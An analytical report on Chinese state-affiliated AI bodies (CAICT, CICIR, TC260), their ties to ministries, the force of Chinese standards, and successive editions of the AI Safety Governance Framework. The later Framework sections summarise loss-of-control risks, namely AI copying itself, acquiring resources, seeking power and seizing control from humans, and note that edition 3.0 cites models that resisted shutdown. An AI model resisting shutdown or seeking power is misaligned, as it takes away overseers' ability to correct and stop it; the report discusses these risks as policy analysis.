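# Chinese State-Affiliated Think Tanks and Standards Bodies as Semi-Official Interlocutors on AI

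## What a semi-official interlocutor is

A semi-official interlocutor is a body that belongs or answers to a state and takes part in talks with foreigners, but has no power to commit that state. Foreign researchers and officials who discuss AI risk with China often meet people from such bodies, who are neither diplomats nor independent scientists. Three of these bodies are especially important for AI.

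The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute directly under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). It tests AI models and writes about AI governance. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a paper by the think tank IAPS, lists it among the most promising Chinese counterparts to the British and American AI safety institutes.

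The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is a foreign-policy think tank in Beijing. Outside analysts link it to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence and security service.

National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) drafts national standards, including many for AI. Every September since 2024, it has also issued an edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework (the Framework), with guidance from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI.

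Anyone who deals with these bodies will want to know how they differ as dialogue partners from the university scientists who also talk to foreigners about AI risk, and how much authority their statements carry. Understanding either question requires some background on diplomatic meetings, Chinese public bodies and Chinese standards.

### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort meetings into "tracks" according to who takes part. In Track 1, governments talk to governments. China and the United Kingdom held a Track 1 meeting when they opened their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as the newsletter *AI Safety in China #21* reported.

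In Track 1.5 dialogues, officials join experts from outside government in an unofficial capacity. The third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue met in Beijing on 25 August 2026 with AI on its agenda. According to Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026), the Chinese side came from government departments, local governments and think tanks, and the American side came from organisations such as the Asia Society.

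Track II (or Track 2) dialogues exclude serving officials. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) cites a dialogue on AI and international security between the Brookings Institution in Washington and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

These labels sort people by employer, which works less well than it sounds. According to Jones's *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, participants in Track II range from people with no official ties, through non-officials who are very close to their governments, to officials "acting in their private capacity". A researcher from a ministry's own institute falls somewhere in the middle of that range. Whether the researcher's presence turns a Track II meeting into Track 1.5 is a judgement call.

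The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) gives several reasons for governments to join unofficial talks even when they settle nothing. Officials at a Track 1.5 meeting can go beyond their talking points because nobody will publish what they say. They can hear reactions to a half-formed idea before it enters the official process. If formal talks break down, the two sides still have somewhere to meet. Occasionally the unofficial channel also produces an agreement. The 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as Track II and ended as Track 1.

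There is a further reason for unofficial meetings with China, at least on nuclear matters. Twomey, a scholar quoted by the Naval Postgraduate School, explains that Chinese officials have traditionally thought their arsenal too small for talks like those between Russia and the United States, so both sides fall back on unofficial meetings. One such series, the China-US Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue, ran from 2004 to 2019. NTI's *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained* recounts that it brought together think-tank experts, retired officials, and serving government and military officers. Official contact on AI has also been intermittent. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in May 2026, ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* described AI safety as "suddenly back on the bilateral agenda".

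Unofficial talks also have drawbacks. Guest and Williams worry that participants may spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems, or accidentally reveal how capable their own country's systems are. The talks also do little good if nobody reports the results to their government, and USIP's experts find that they succeed most when they have some connection to formal policymaking. An institute that belongs to a ministry already has that connection, which is probably much of its appeal to a foreign organiser.

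### Public institutions

CAICT is a *shiye danwei*, usually translated as "public institution". The State Council's *Provisional Regulations for the Registration and Management of Public Institutions* (2004) define this as a social service organisation that a state organ, or another organisation using state assets, sets up to work in education, science, culture, health and similar fields. Both ministries and Party organs have such institutes.

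CAICT is legally separate from MIIT, the ministry that owns it. It has its own name, staff and funds and bears its own civil liability, so its reports are not automatically MIIT documents. But it must follow state policy as well as the law, and State Council regulations require it to file a compliance report by the end of March each year with the authority that approved its creation.

Parent bodies control their institutes to very different degrees, and an institute's legal category is a poor guide to how much. The World Bank's *Deepening public service unit reform to improve service delivery* (2005) counted more than a million public institutions, with around 30 million staff. Their range is evident in an older Shanghai reform plan, described in CECC's *Shanghai Initiates Civil Society Reforms*, which proposed to privatise the institutions that resembled businesses and absorb into government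 those with strong administrative functions. After years of reform, Cao and Shen (2020), in *Public Institutions*, still complain of "excessive administration" and mixed forms of organisation.

CAICT is both inside and outside the Chinese government, depending on the purpose. Visitors from London or Washington tend to ask which of the two a body is, and there may be no equivalent to CAICT in their own countries. An American might think of RAND, which does a great deal of research for the US government, but RAND is a private non-profit and no department owns it.

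The category also fails to separate the semi-official bodies from the scientists, because it includes public universities: a Tsinghua professor and a CAICT engineer both work for public institutions. Some prominent academics also have government ties. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) names three people elevated by China's AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. They are Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner; Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council; and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. The two kinds of partner can differ only in degree, depending on the organ above them, the work it asks for and the access it gives.

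TC260 is a different kind of body, a technical committee for national standards. Under the State Administration for Market Regulation's general rules on national standards, the *国家标准管理办法* (2022), the state standardisation authority sets up such committees of interested parties and delegates drafting and technical review to them. The authority then approves, numbers and issues the standards.

### What a Chinese standard obliges anyone to do

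The Standardisation Law (*中华人民共和国标准化法*, National People's Congress, 2017) divides national standards into mandatory ones and recommended ones, which the state encourages but does not require. Nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that falls short of a mandatory standard. Offenders face civil liability, a mark on their credit record and, if the breach is a crime, prosecution. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *强制性国家标准管理办法* (2020) also requires each mandatory standard to have an identified enforcement authority and a legal basis for punishing breaches.

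Below these are documents for fields where the technology is still changing. The state authority can issue a "guiding technical document", which the draft rules in *国家标准化指导性技术文件管理规定* (2024) describe as material for reference, some of which may later become a national standard. TC260 also publishes technical documents, and its secretariat adopts "practice guides". Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted practice guide to cybersecurity standards-technical requirements for network data labelling* (2026) records one on labelling network data. Some of these guides are close to consumer advice. One, summarised in USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, tells individual users to get AI services through legitimate channels and to remember that the output may be wrong.

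| Document | Code | Issued by | Force on its own | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard | GB | State Council, or a body it authorises | Binding, with penalties | GB 45438-2025, labelling of AI-generated content |
| Recommended national standard | GB/T | State standardisation authority | State encourages use | GB/T 45654-2025, basic requirements for generative AI services |
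| Guiding technical document | GB/Z | State standardisation authority | Reference only | GB/Z 41288-2022, protection of industrial control systems |
| TC260 technical document | TC260 number | TC260 | None | TC260-003, forerunner of GB/T 45654-2025 |
| Practice guide | TC260 number | TC260's secretariat | None | Safety advice for individual users of AI services |

Mandatory standards are rare in this field. Xi and Liu (2026), in *The Reference to Standards in Cybersecurity Laws*, searched the national standards platform and found 568 national standards on network and information security. Five were mandatory, including the standard on labelling AI-generated content. IAPS describes the Framework as voluntary, which places it near the bottom of the table.

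A voluntary standard can still become binding. Xi and Liu explain that compliance becomes compulsory when a law cites the standard, although they calculate that the main cybersecurity statutes extend to only about 0.3 per cent of the standards they counted. The Standardisation Law also requires a company to comply with any standard it publicly declares that it follows.

In AI, non-binding technical documents gain influence mainly through service registration. China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI set out rather abstract duties, and ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* explains that providers must submit documents showing how they meet these duties when they register a service. The Measures also call for a security assessment, for which TC260-003 supplied clear criteria, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. A company that wants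 to launch a chatbot therefore has good reason to follow TC260-003, even though no law requires it to.

Texts can also become more official over time. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) traces one set of requirements from a TC260 technical document in February 2024, through a draft national standard that May, to a final version in April 2025. Foreigners could not read the final version immediately. According to the translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the authorities issued the standard on 25 April, TC260 put it online on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 November.

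### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". English speakers who work on AI mostly use "safety" for harm that comes from accidents, misuse or the behaviour of the system itself, and "security" for defence against attackers or threats to the state. A Chinese drafter need not choose between these meanings, so translators have to, and they disagree about which English word to use.

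English versions of Chinese AI documents use both "security" and "safety." TC260 used "security" in its own English title for TC260-003, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, but the translators at Georgetown University's CSET say in a note that they chose "safety" in most places. The English version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* uses "safety" in its title and "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security" in its first principle. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019) has a passage on the "security implications" of AI that immediately discusses Asimov's laws of robotics, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, which most English readers would associate with safety.

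Foreigners can seriously misread a Chinese promise of "AI safety" if they take it to mean protection against catastrophe. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that Western analysts made this mistake about a pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. It bases this argument on the generative AI standards that took effect in November 2025. The standards list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require developers to test their models against a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Ten of the 17 signatories had helped draft the standards, so China Media Project concludes that the standards are probably a fair guide to what the pledge meant.

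That last step is weaker than the rest, because a company can help write rules on political content and also worry about systems that escape control. The article also reports, but doubts, the view of Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment that official uses of *anquan* have begun to include existential risk. Still, the standards show that the word alone reveals little about which hazards a document covers. A reader has to check which ones it lists and which of those a developer must test for.

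### Four questions about authority

People who ask whether a statement from CAICT, CICIR or TC260 is "authoritative" may be asking any of four questions, and the answers can differ for the same document.

Does the text bind anyone? The class of document settles most of this, and registration practice much of the rest.

A text can state the government's position without binding anyone. TC260 says it wrote the first Framework to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which the Chinese government announced in 2023. That ties the document to official policy, but it does not mean that every risk it lists reflects a considered view of the leadership.

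In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) read the second edition of the Framework as a roadmap for future standards. They also find in it growing concern about loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. If they are right, the Framework is useful for predicting policy even if no company ever has to obey it.

Only people with a mandate to negotiate can promise what the Chinese state will do. TC260 cannot issue even a recommended national standard by itself, and a researcher in a Track II meeting does not speak for any government.

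No single kind of evidence answers all four questions. Organisational records show who owns and staffs a body, but not what instructions its people bring to a meeting. Published texts show what an institute was willing to print, and comparing them with later rules and model tests can show whether an idea was taken up. Even a close match may only mean that the institute already knew what its ministry had decided. Attendance lists show who was at a meeting. Interviews offer better evidence of what was said there and who reported it to whom, but they depend on memory and on what people inside the system feel free to tell a foreigner. Studies of influence try to trace an idea from a meeting or report to a decision, but in China the last part of that process is usually not public.

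## Who owns, directs and staffs the three bodies

Organisational records are the easiest evidence to find about the three bodies, but their quality varies widely. CAICT publicly names its parent ministry, and Chinese officials announce who chairs TC260. CICIR has disclosed far less, so most of the evidence for its link to the MSS comes from outside the institute.

### CAICT

CAICT dates its founding to 1957, when it was the research academy of the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications. As Beijing reorganised the ministry, the academy became the Telecommunications Research Institute of the Ministry of Information Industry in 1998, and of MIIT in 2008, according to its member profile at the Enterprise Ethereum Alliance, a blockchain trade group. People in the industry still sometimes used an older English name, the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research (CATR), when DigiChina's *Knowledge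 Base* (2018) profiled the institute. The founding date alone tells us little, because Datang, a telecommunications group, also traces its academy to a posts and telecommunications institute of 1957, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Academy of Telecommunications Technology*. The two organisations probably share an ancestor.

CAICT's place under MIIT is undisputed. China described it in an April 2025 submission to the UN's telecommunications agency, which carries the abstract on its website (ITU, 2025). CAICT has clients in both government and industry, and in an English profile reproduced by GSA, a mobile industry association, it calls itself a think tank "for the government" and a development platform "for the industry".

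CAICT gives the government a lot of regulatory support. DigiChina describes it as a key technical certifier in the 5G trials that MIIT oversaw. Its experts contributed to the Cybersecurity Law, and it is one of the outside organisations certified to take part in security reviews of network products under that law. It can therefore help write a rule and later help check products against it.

CAICT's industrial work is mainly testing. It runs its testing and certification business under the brand China Telecommunication Technology Labs, according to the Car Connectivity Consortium's *China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)*. It also has a company in Baoding. A profile on the Chinese recruitment site Zhaopin describes the company as a base for making instruments and for testing 5G equipment, connected cars, industrial networks and new energy products. The company also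 hosts a technical platform to support regulators. It is unclear how much of CAICT's income comes from testing and how much comes from MIIT.

CAICT has tested AI systems since 2018. In 2021 it tested 107 products and services from more than 60 companies, according to the IAPS paper *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. Several experts told IAPS that companies take part largely so they can show customers a good score. CAICT therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with AI developers as well as with its ministry.

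CAICT has two units that deal with AI, its AI Institute and an MIIT Key Laboratory for evaluating AI technology and applications. The AI Institute recently organised a round of tests on robots and other "embodied" AI, which six companies completed, according to SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025*. Ministries direct the research of laboratories like the second unit, but this one seems to have little independence from CAICT. An expert told IAPS that it does technical work under CAICT's management, and every account IAPS found of its activities prominently mentioned CAICT.

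CAICT also leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which brings together companies, universities and other organisations. By 2021 the Alliance had more than 500 members, according to a CSET report that *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites, and most were large companies that did not specialise in AI. CAICT helps to organise the Alliance's working groups on safety and security governance, on ethics, and on policy and law. The policy group has discussed a draft AI law by Chinese legal scholars. The ethics group's panel of guiding experts comes almost entirely from the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven universities with especially close ties to the Chinese military.

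Foreign organisations sometimes deal with the Alliance directly. In June 2025 it signed a memorandum of understanding with GSMA, the global association of mobile operators, at a trade show in Shanghai. Most of the Alliance's members are companies, but an organisation that signs with it is to a large extent signing with CAICT, which MIIT owns. The CAICT laboratory's website, for example, is a subdomain of the Alliance's.

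### TC260

The Standardisation Administration of China (SAC) approves TC260's standards, but SESEC (2024) describes the committee as working under the CAC, SAC and MIIT together.

The CAC has the most visible role of the three because it supplies the chair. Wang Jingtao, the current chair, is a deputy director of the CAC. He came from the National Administration of State Secrets Protection, where he was deputy head, according to China Daily. USITO's *TC260 New Committee Opened To Foreign Participation* reported when the committee began its second term that an earlier chair, Wang Xiujun, was also a CAC vice minister. The position appears to depend on senior rank at the CAC rather than on expertise in standards.

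The seven vice chairs of that second-term committee indicate which other agencies have a stake. They came from the CAC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security, a national centre for evaluating IT security, and the authorities for encryption, certification and state secrets. Membership rose from 48 to 81, with more companies, and four foreign companies became full members for the first time. The secretary-general was a vice president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which also housed the secretariat.

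TC260 directly employs few of the people who do its technical work. At its December 2024 meetings, the speakers on AI included Hao Chunliang of CESI and Ren Kui of Zhejiang University, who had helped to draft the mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content. SESEC's *Agenda of SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) lists talks by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, by Huawei's chief AI security expert and by an executive of the security company NSFOCUS. A foreigner who meets "someone from TC260" may want to ask who employs that person, since it could be a regulator, a ministry's institute, a university or a company that the standards will cover.

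TC260 has held a "standards week" twice a year since 2017, and the one in December 2024 drew more than 900 experts from over 300 organisations. Foreigners can attend some of the event. According to SESEC, more than 30 experts from the international standards committees on security and consumer privacy came to the September 2025 session in Kunming.

Working groups do most of the detailed work. At that Kunming session there were seven, covering cryptography, authentication, security assessment, communications, security management, data, and emerging technology. AI used to fall under emerging technology, but by March 2026 it had its own working group, WG9, which was considering proposals on AI agents, code generation, and chatbots that imitate people.

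The committee has also changed its name from the National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee. SESEC used "Cybersecurity" in the name for a February 2024 notice but went back to the old name in its report on the December 2024 meetings, so the number 260 is a safer search term than either name.

A national standard takes a fairly long route through this system:

1. A working group considers a proposal. Sometimes a regulator is the source, as with the labelling standard, which the CAC proposed and TC260 had to carry out.
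2. The committee's leaders choose what to forward to SAC. At one meeting in 2018, SESEC reported, they agreed to send it proposals for 11 new standards and drafts of 18 others.
3. SAC publishes a list of approved projects. In April 2024 it listed eight on network security, and TC260 asked its working groups to plan for a deadline in September 2025, according to DataGuidance's *China*.
4. The working group writes a draft and TC260 invites public comment. SESEC's *National Standards Projects under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026) gives the stage of each project. A method for grading the security risks of AI applications was still "under drafting" that month.
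5. The revised draft goes back to SAC for approval.

Documents that TC260 issues in its own name can skip most of this. At the March 2026 plenary, for example, its secretariat simply released five technical reports, including one on AI agents. The committee did adopt internal rules in October 2024 for drafting and managing one type of lesser document, its practice guides, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted TC260 cybersecurity standards practice guidelines* (2024).

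### CICIR and the Ministry of State Security

The fullest public account of CICIR's organisation is *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011), by the Open Source Center, a US intelligence unit that analysed published material. The profile states that CICIR is affiliated with the MSS. This statement is based on media reports and is not a wider US intelligence judgement, since a notice on every page explains that the profile uses only selected media and that other parts of the US government were not involved. The profile is therefore only as reliable as the items it collects, which vary widely in quality.

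In 2011, the Center found that CICIR's website gave no details of any link with the MSS and did not name the part of the state that owned CICIR. According to the site, CICIR began in 1980, after the State Council called for new institutes of international studies. It published journals, trained graduate students, exchanged visits with foreign scholars, carried out research commissioned by the government and sent results to "relevant government departments".

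The most persuasive evidence in the profile is that in January 2009 *Liaowang*, a magazine published by the state news agency Xinhua, described CICIR as "subordinate" to the MSS. The Center called this a rare exception to the silence of Chinese media. An official magazine has no obvious motive to invent such a link, and its editors were well placed to know. But this is a single remark, and it does not explain what being subordinate involves.

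David Shambaugh, an American scholar of China, wrote in a 2002 article in *The China Quarterly* that the MSS "pays most of" CICIR's bills, but that CICIR's main customer was the Communist Party's leading group on foreign affairs, to which it had always been subordinate. His account is the best available evidence on CICIR's funding, but it is more than twenty years old. Shambaugh also wrote that CICIR's leaders all had long careers in intelligence. That claim deserves less weight because, as the Center noted, it came "without elaboration".

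The careers of CICIR's leaders provide limited evidence about its ties to the Ministry of State Security. Geng Huichang was president of CICIR from 1990 to 1993 and became Minister of State Security in 2007, according to Hong Kong newspapers. The Center looked for other senior people who had worked at both organizations and found none, but it found that nearly half of CICIR's senior leaders had taught or studied at the University of International Relations in Beijing. Shambaugh says the government founded that university to train intelligence personnel. Many people study at such a university without becoming spies, so this is weak evidence about any individual.

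*Yuan Peng*, a Wikipedia biography, cites media reports that Yuan, a former CICIR president, is now a vice minister of state security under the name Yuan Yikun. Yuan had been a visiting fellow at Brookings and a board member of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. If the reports are right, Yuan is the second former CICIR president to reach the top ranks of the MSS, which would be hard to put down to chance. However, the reports depend on matching one person to two names, and a Wikipedia article is not enough to confirm them.

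Other sources add little. *Cheng Ming* and *Chien Shao*, two Hong Kong magazines that the Center thought prone to sensationalism, both said that CICIR did research for the MSS but disagreed about whether it was the ministry's "Eighth Bureau". The Wikipedia biography calls it the eleventh. The newsletter *Intelligence Online* described a trip by three CICIR researchers to Ukraine as intelligence gathering. The Center dates the trip to October 2007 but the newsletter's report of it to March 2007, so at least one date must be wrong.

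The Washington Times (2011) went further than the profile itself, calling it a CIA report and describing Cui Liru, then CICIR's president, as a longtime MSS officer working undercover. The Center's biography of Cui lists research posts and two years at China's mission to the United Nations, but does not identify him as an intelligence officer.

More recent writers treat the link as settled. Lee (2020), in *China's think tanks*, calls CICIR "affiliated with" the MSS, as does the China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese elite politics. *Original Source*, the translation site of the Washington think tank CSIS, uses "affiliated with" on one page and "under" on another. These descriptions show a consensus among specialists, but they are not independent confirmations, because writers usually take one-line descriptions of an institute from earlier ones.

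CICIR very likely belongs to the MSS in some form, since Geng's career, *Liaowang* and Shambaugh are different kinds of evidence and they agree. Its exact rank inside the ministry is much less certain. MSS ownership would not mean that CICIR's researchers are undercover officers, because an intelligence service also needs analysts who read newspapers.

Shambaugh calls CICIR China's oldest think tank on international relations and the only one that kept working during the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976, yet it opened in 1980. The magazine *Chien Shao* claimed that CICIR had been a bureau of the Party's Central Investigation Department, which became part of the new MSS in 1983. On that account, an existing intelligence unit took a public name in 1980. The magazine is a poor source, but its account would explain how CICIR could have been working before it officially opened.

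### CICIR's staff and technology units

In 2011 CICIR had 380 staff, including 150 research fellows and associate fellows. Most of its units covered a region or country, and the United States received the most attention. Between June 2009 and December 2010, 53 per cent of the non-domestic articles in its main Chinese journal were about the United States or relations with it. A Department of International Exchanges invited foreign experts and dealt with embassies.

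None of the 21 institutes, centres and divisions then had AI in its name. The closest was the Institute of Information and Social Development Studies under Zhang Li, which studied information security policy worldwide, the social effects of computing and public opinion online. Zhang also directed the centre for crisis management. Li Wei's Institute of Security and Arms Control Studies covered cybersecurity alongside terrorism and nuclear weapons, and Jiang Yong's economic security centre covered the security of science and technology. CICIR had also held symposia on advanced technology and international relations in 2006 and 2008. The list of units is too old to show who writes about AI there today, but it suggests that CICIR came to the subject through state security and foreign policy, whereas CAICT came through telecommunications engineering.

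CICIR also writes for readers inside the government. Lee recounts that in May 2020 the *South China Morning Post* described an internal CICIR report warning that hostility after the coronavirus outbreak could push relations with the United States into confrontation. A foreigner at a CICIR meeting can reasonably expect some account of it to reach the government in the same way, though the existence of such reporting does not show what is passed on.

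### The CAC, MIIT and AI standards

In December 2024, three months after TC260 released the first edition of the Framework, MIIT set up an AI standards committee, usually called MIIT/TC1. It was the ministry's first technical committee of this kind, according to Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2024). MIIT/TC1 writes industry standards, which a ministry issues for the sectors it oversees, while TC260 drafts national standards.

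The new committee's field overlaps heavily with TC260's, so the companies represented on it now have more than one committee to lobby on AI safety. MIIT's founding plan assigns it the identification and prevention of AI risks, safety governance, ethics, data security and information security, as well as subjects such as terminology and datasets. CAICT hosts the secretariat and pays for its work. MLex's *China's MIIT forms AI-standardization committee with industry leaders* (2024) counts 41 members, including people from the three big telecommunications operators and from SenseTime. TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI standardization technical committee* (2024) reports that executives from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei also sit on it.

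A third committee, TC28, drafts national standards on information technology and has had a subcommittee on AI since 2020. Xiong Jijun, an MIIT vice minister, became chair of TC28 in May 2026, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC 28 Announces New Term at 2026 First Standards Week* (2026). The committee's vice chairs include officials from the Central Military Commission's equipment department and from the defence industry agency, according to SESEC's *Composition Plan of the 5th National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardization* (2026).

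| Committee | Standards it writes | Chair | Host of the secretariat | Host's parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260, cybersecurity | National | Deputy director of the CAC | CESI | MIIT |
| TC28, information technology | National | Vice minister of MIIT | CESI | MIIT |
| MIIT/TC1, AI | Industry | An invited expert, under the founding plan | CAICT | MIIT |

In 2018 DigiChina read CAICT's white papers, including one on AI safety, partly as an attempt by MIIT to claim a role while competing parts of the party-state were setting technical standards. The creation of MIIT/TC1 fits that reading. If that reading is right, a CAICT paper on AI risk may be an attempt to secure a role for MIIT as well as an opinion about risk. Such a paper is not necessarily China's settled view, since the CAC might describe the risks differently.

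But the last column of the table suggests that the two camps are not fully separate. A translator's note to CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021) identifies CESI as a think tank subordinate to MIIT. So the CAC chairs TC260, while an institute under MIIT, its supposed rival, runs the committee's office. Personnel may overlap too. TC260's secretary-general in September 2025 was Yang Xudong, and a Yang Xudong from MIIT's electronics department is a vice chair of TC28 on the 2026 roster. If these are the same person, a senior MIIT official has held the top administrative post in a committee that the CAC leads.

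The CAC and MIIT also publish together. MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), the national guide to AI standards, lists the CAC as a co-author under its Party title, the office of the Party's cyberspace commission. Duplication also extends beyond these two agencies. When SAC approved 17 TC260 projects in February 2024, most already had counterparts among the Ministry of Public Security's standards, and SESEC could not tell whether the new standards would cite or replace them. The overlapping claims to AI safety probably amount to rivalry, but the CAC and MIIT still work together.

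CAICT's experts sit on TC260's working groups, which matters to foreigners who try to check one Chinese source against another. If a CAICT engineer expresses a worry about AI agents and the same worry appears in a TC260 document, that may not show that MIIT and the CAC agree, because the engineer may have helped to write the document.

### From ownership to instruction

Knowing who can instruct a body does not show whether anyone told it to write a particular sentence, and instructions seldom become public. The labelling standard is unusual because a record shows that the CAC proposed it. The March 2026 agenda for TC260's AI group lists the titles of six new proposals but not their origins. Any of them could have come from a regulator, a company that wanted a rule to suit its product, or an engineer with a good idea.

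The same gap exists at CICIR, even if all the claims about its ties to the MSS are true. Its researchers wrote only 26 per cent of the articles in its main Chinese journal in the period that the Open Source Center surveyed. Scholars at leading universities and other think tanks, including Fudan and the Central Party School, wrote another 36 per cent. The MSS may pay most of the publisher's bills, but that is poor evidence of who chose the wording of articles by outside scholars.

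## The AI Safety Governance Framework, edition by edition

TC260 has released each edition of the Framework in Chinese and English during the CAC's annual cybersecurity week, so foreign readers can see what the drafters changed each year without waiting for a translation. The editions themselves are worth reading because several published comparisons credit edition 2.0 with ideas that were already in 1.0.

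### Who organised the drafting

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024. The committee led the work and gathered views from across the Chinese AI community, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

A different body, the national computer emergency response centre (CNCERT-CC), organised edition 2.0. It brought together AI institutions, research institutes and companies, according to the CAC's announcement of 15 September 2025, which Geopolitechs translates. Edition 2.0 was still a TC260 technical document. TC260 again led the work on edition 3.0, which it released on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two of the bodies TC260 worked with, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's centre for data and technical support.

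These changes probably matter less than they seem to, because Sheehan and Singer place CNCERT-CC under the CAC, as they do TC260.

Many more organisations contributed to 2.0. According to Sheehan and Singer, its acknowledgements include the most influential technical organisations close to the government, as well as leading laboratories, universities and companies. They name only Alibaba and Huawei, so their account does not show whether CAICT took part. Acknowledgements are also weak evidence of influence, since a listed contributor may have drafted a whole chapter or sent a single comment.

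State newspapers tend to attribute the Framework to the Chinese government. Lin (2025), in the Science and Technology Daily article *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, wrote that "the Chinese government" had drafted 2.0. An editor's note in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) named the Chinese government as the issuer of 3.0. But the title page of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) names only the committee, and anyone who quotes the document would be wise to attribute it to the committee alone.

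### How the Framework matches risks to measures

According to Xinhua, the editions share a core logic of classifying risks, responding to them with technology, and adding governance measures. Since 2025 the framework has used three classes of risk. "Inherent" risks come from the technology itself, "application" risks come from its use, and "derivative" risks are wider effects on society and the environment.

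A medical chatbot can pose inherent, application and derivative risks. If it invents a drug dose because language models sometimes make things up, the risk is inherent. If a hospital employee types confidential records into it and they leak, that is an application risk. If medical students rely on it so heavily that they never learn to diagnose, that is a derivative risk.

The framework then proposes technical measures for developers, service providers and users, along with governance measures that also involve regulators and industry associations. For example, one application risk that TC260 lists in 1.0 is that AI will help non-experts obtain weapons of mass destruction. The technical measures include keeping sensitive weapons data out of training sets and tracing what people ultimately use an AI system for. The governance measures include tighter management of end use and grading AI systems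 by risk. A table at the end matches risks to both kinds of measure.

The text of version 1.0 has only two classes of risk, inherent and application. Version 2.0 added a third, derivative risks, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains. Geopolitechs incorrectly describes 1.0 as having all three.

| | Edition 1.0 | Edition 2.0 | Edition 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 9 September 2024 | 15 September 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
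| Organiser of the drafting | TC260 | CNCERT-CC | TC260, with the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a CAC data centre |
| Principles | Inclusiveness and prudence; agile governance; technology combined with management; open cooperation | Adds trustworthy application and preventing loss of control | Five, covering the same subjects |
| Risk classes | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative | The same three, with separate headings for agents and embodied AI |
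| Technical measures | Include filtering weapons data out of training sets | Include circuit breakers and "one-click control" | A set for each of the three classes |
| Governance measures | Include registering systems above a capability threshold | Include a safety assessment system and five risk levels | Include a regulatory "sandbox" |
| Safety guidelines | Arranged by type of developer, provider or user | Arranged by stage of a system's life | Arranged by stage of a system's life |
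| Appendices | Table matching risks to measures | Include principles for trustworthy AI | Risk grading; managing the risks of agents; principles for trustworthy AI |
| Catastrophic risk | AI could help non-experts make and use weapons of mass destruction | Extremists and terrorists could obtain weapons knowledge through AI | Calls for research on consensus norms for catastrophic risks |
| Loss of control | AI may in future try to seize control from humans | Humans must keep the final decision | AI must always remain under human control; cites models that resisted shutdown |

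### Edition 1.0: weapons and runaway AI

The newsletter AI Safety in China credited version 1.0 with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks", meaning risks from the most capable models. The relevant passages are short but direct.

Under "real-world risks", TC260 warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The same paragraph covers cyber weapons that find and exploit software vulnerabilities automatically.

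The framework covers loss of control in one sentence, the last item under "ethical risks", after discrimination and the disruption of traditional views on employment, fertility and education. TC260 sees a future risk that AI will acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. Most of that list is familiar from Western writing on AI risk, though many Western researchers would leave out self-awareness, since a system could do everything else on the list without it.

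TC260 proposes much less technical protection against this risk than against weapons. Under ethical risks, it offers only two technical measures. One is to filter training data and check outputs for discrimination. The other is to equip AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors with efficient emergency controls. Emergency controls could help stop a runaway system in a power station, but they would not help anyone notice that a model had copied itself to another server.

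TC260's general governance measures included a proposal to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold", for which it gave no figure, and to require these systems to have safety protection from design to maintenance. It also called for emergency plans and drills, and for research on how to correct errors in AI decisions. It said users in key sectors should keep AI under human control and be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident.

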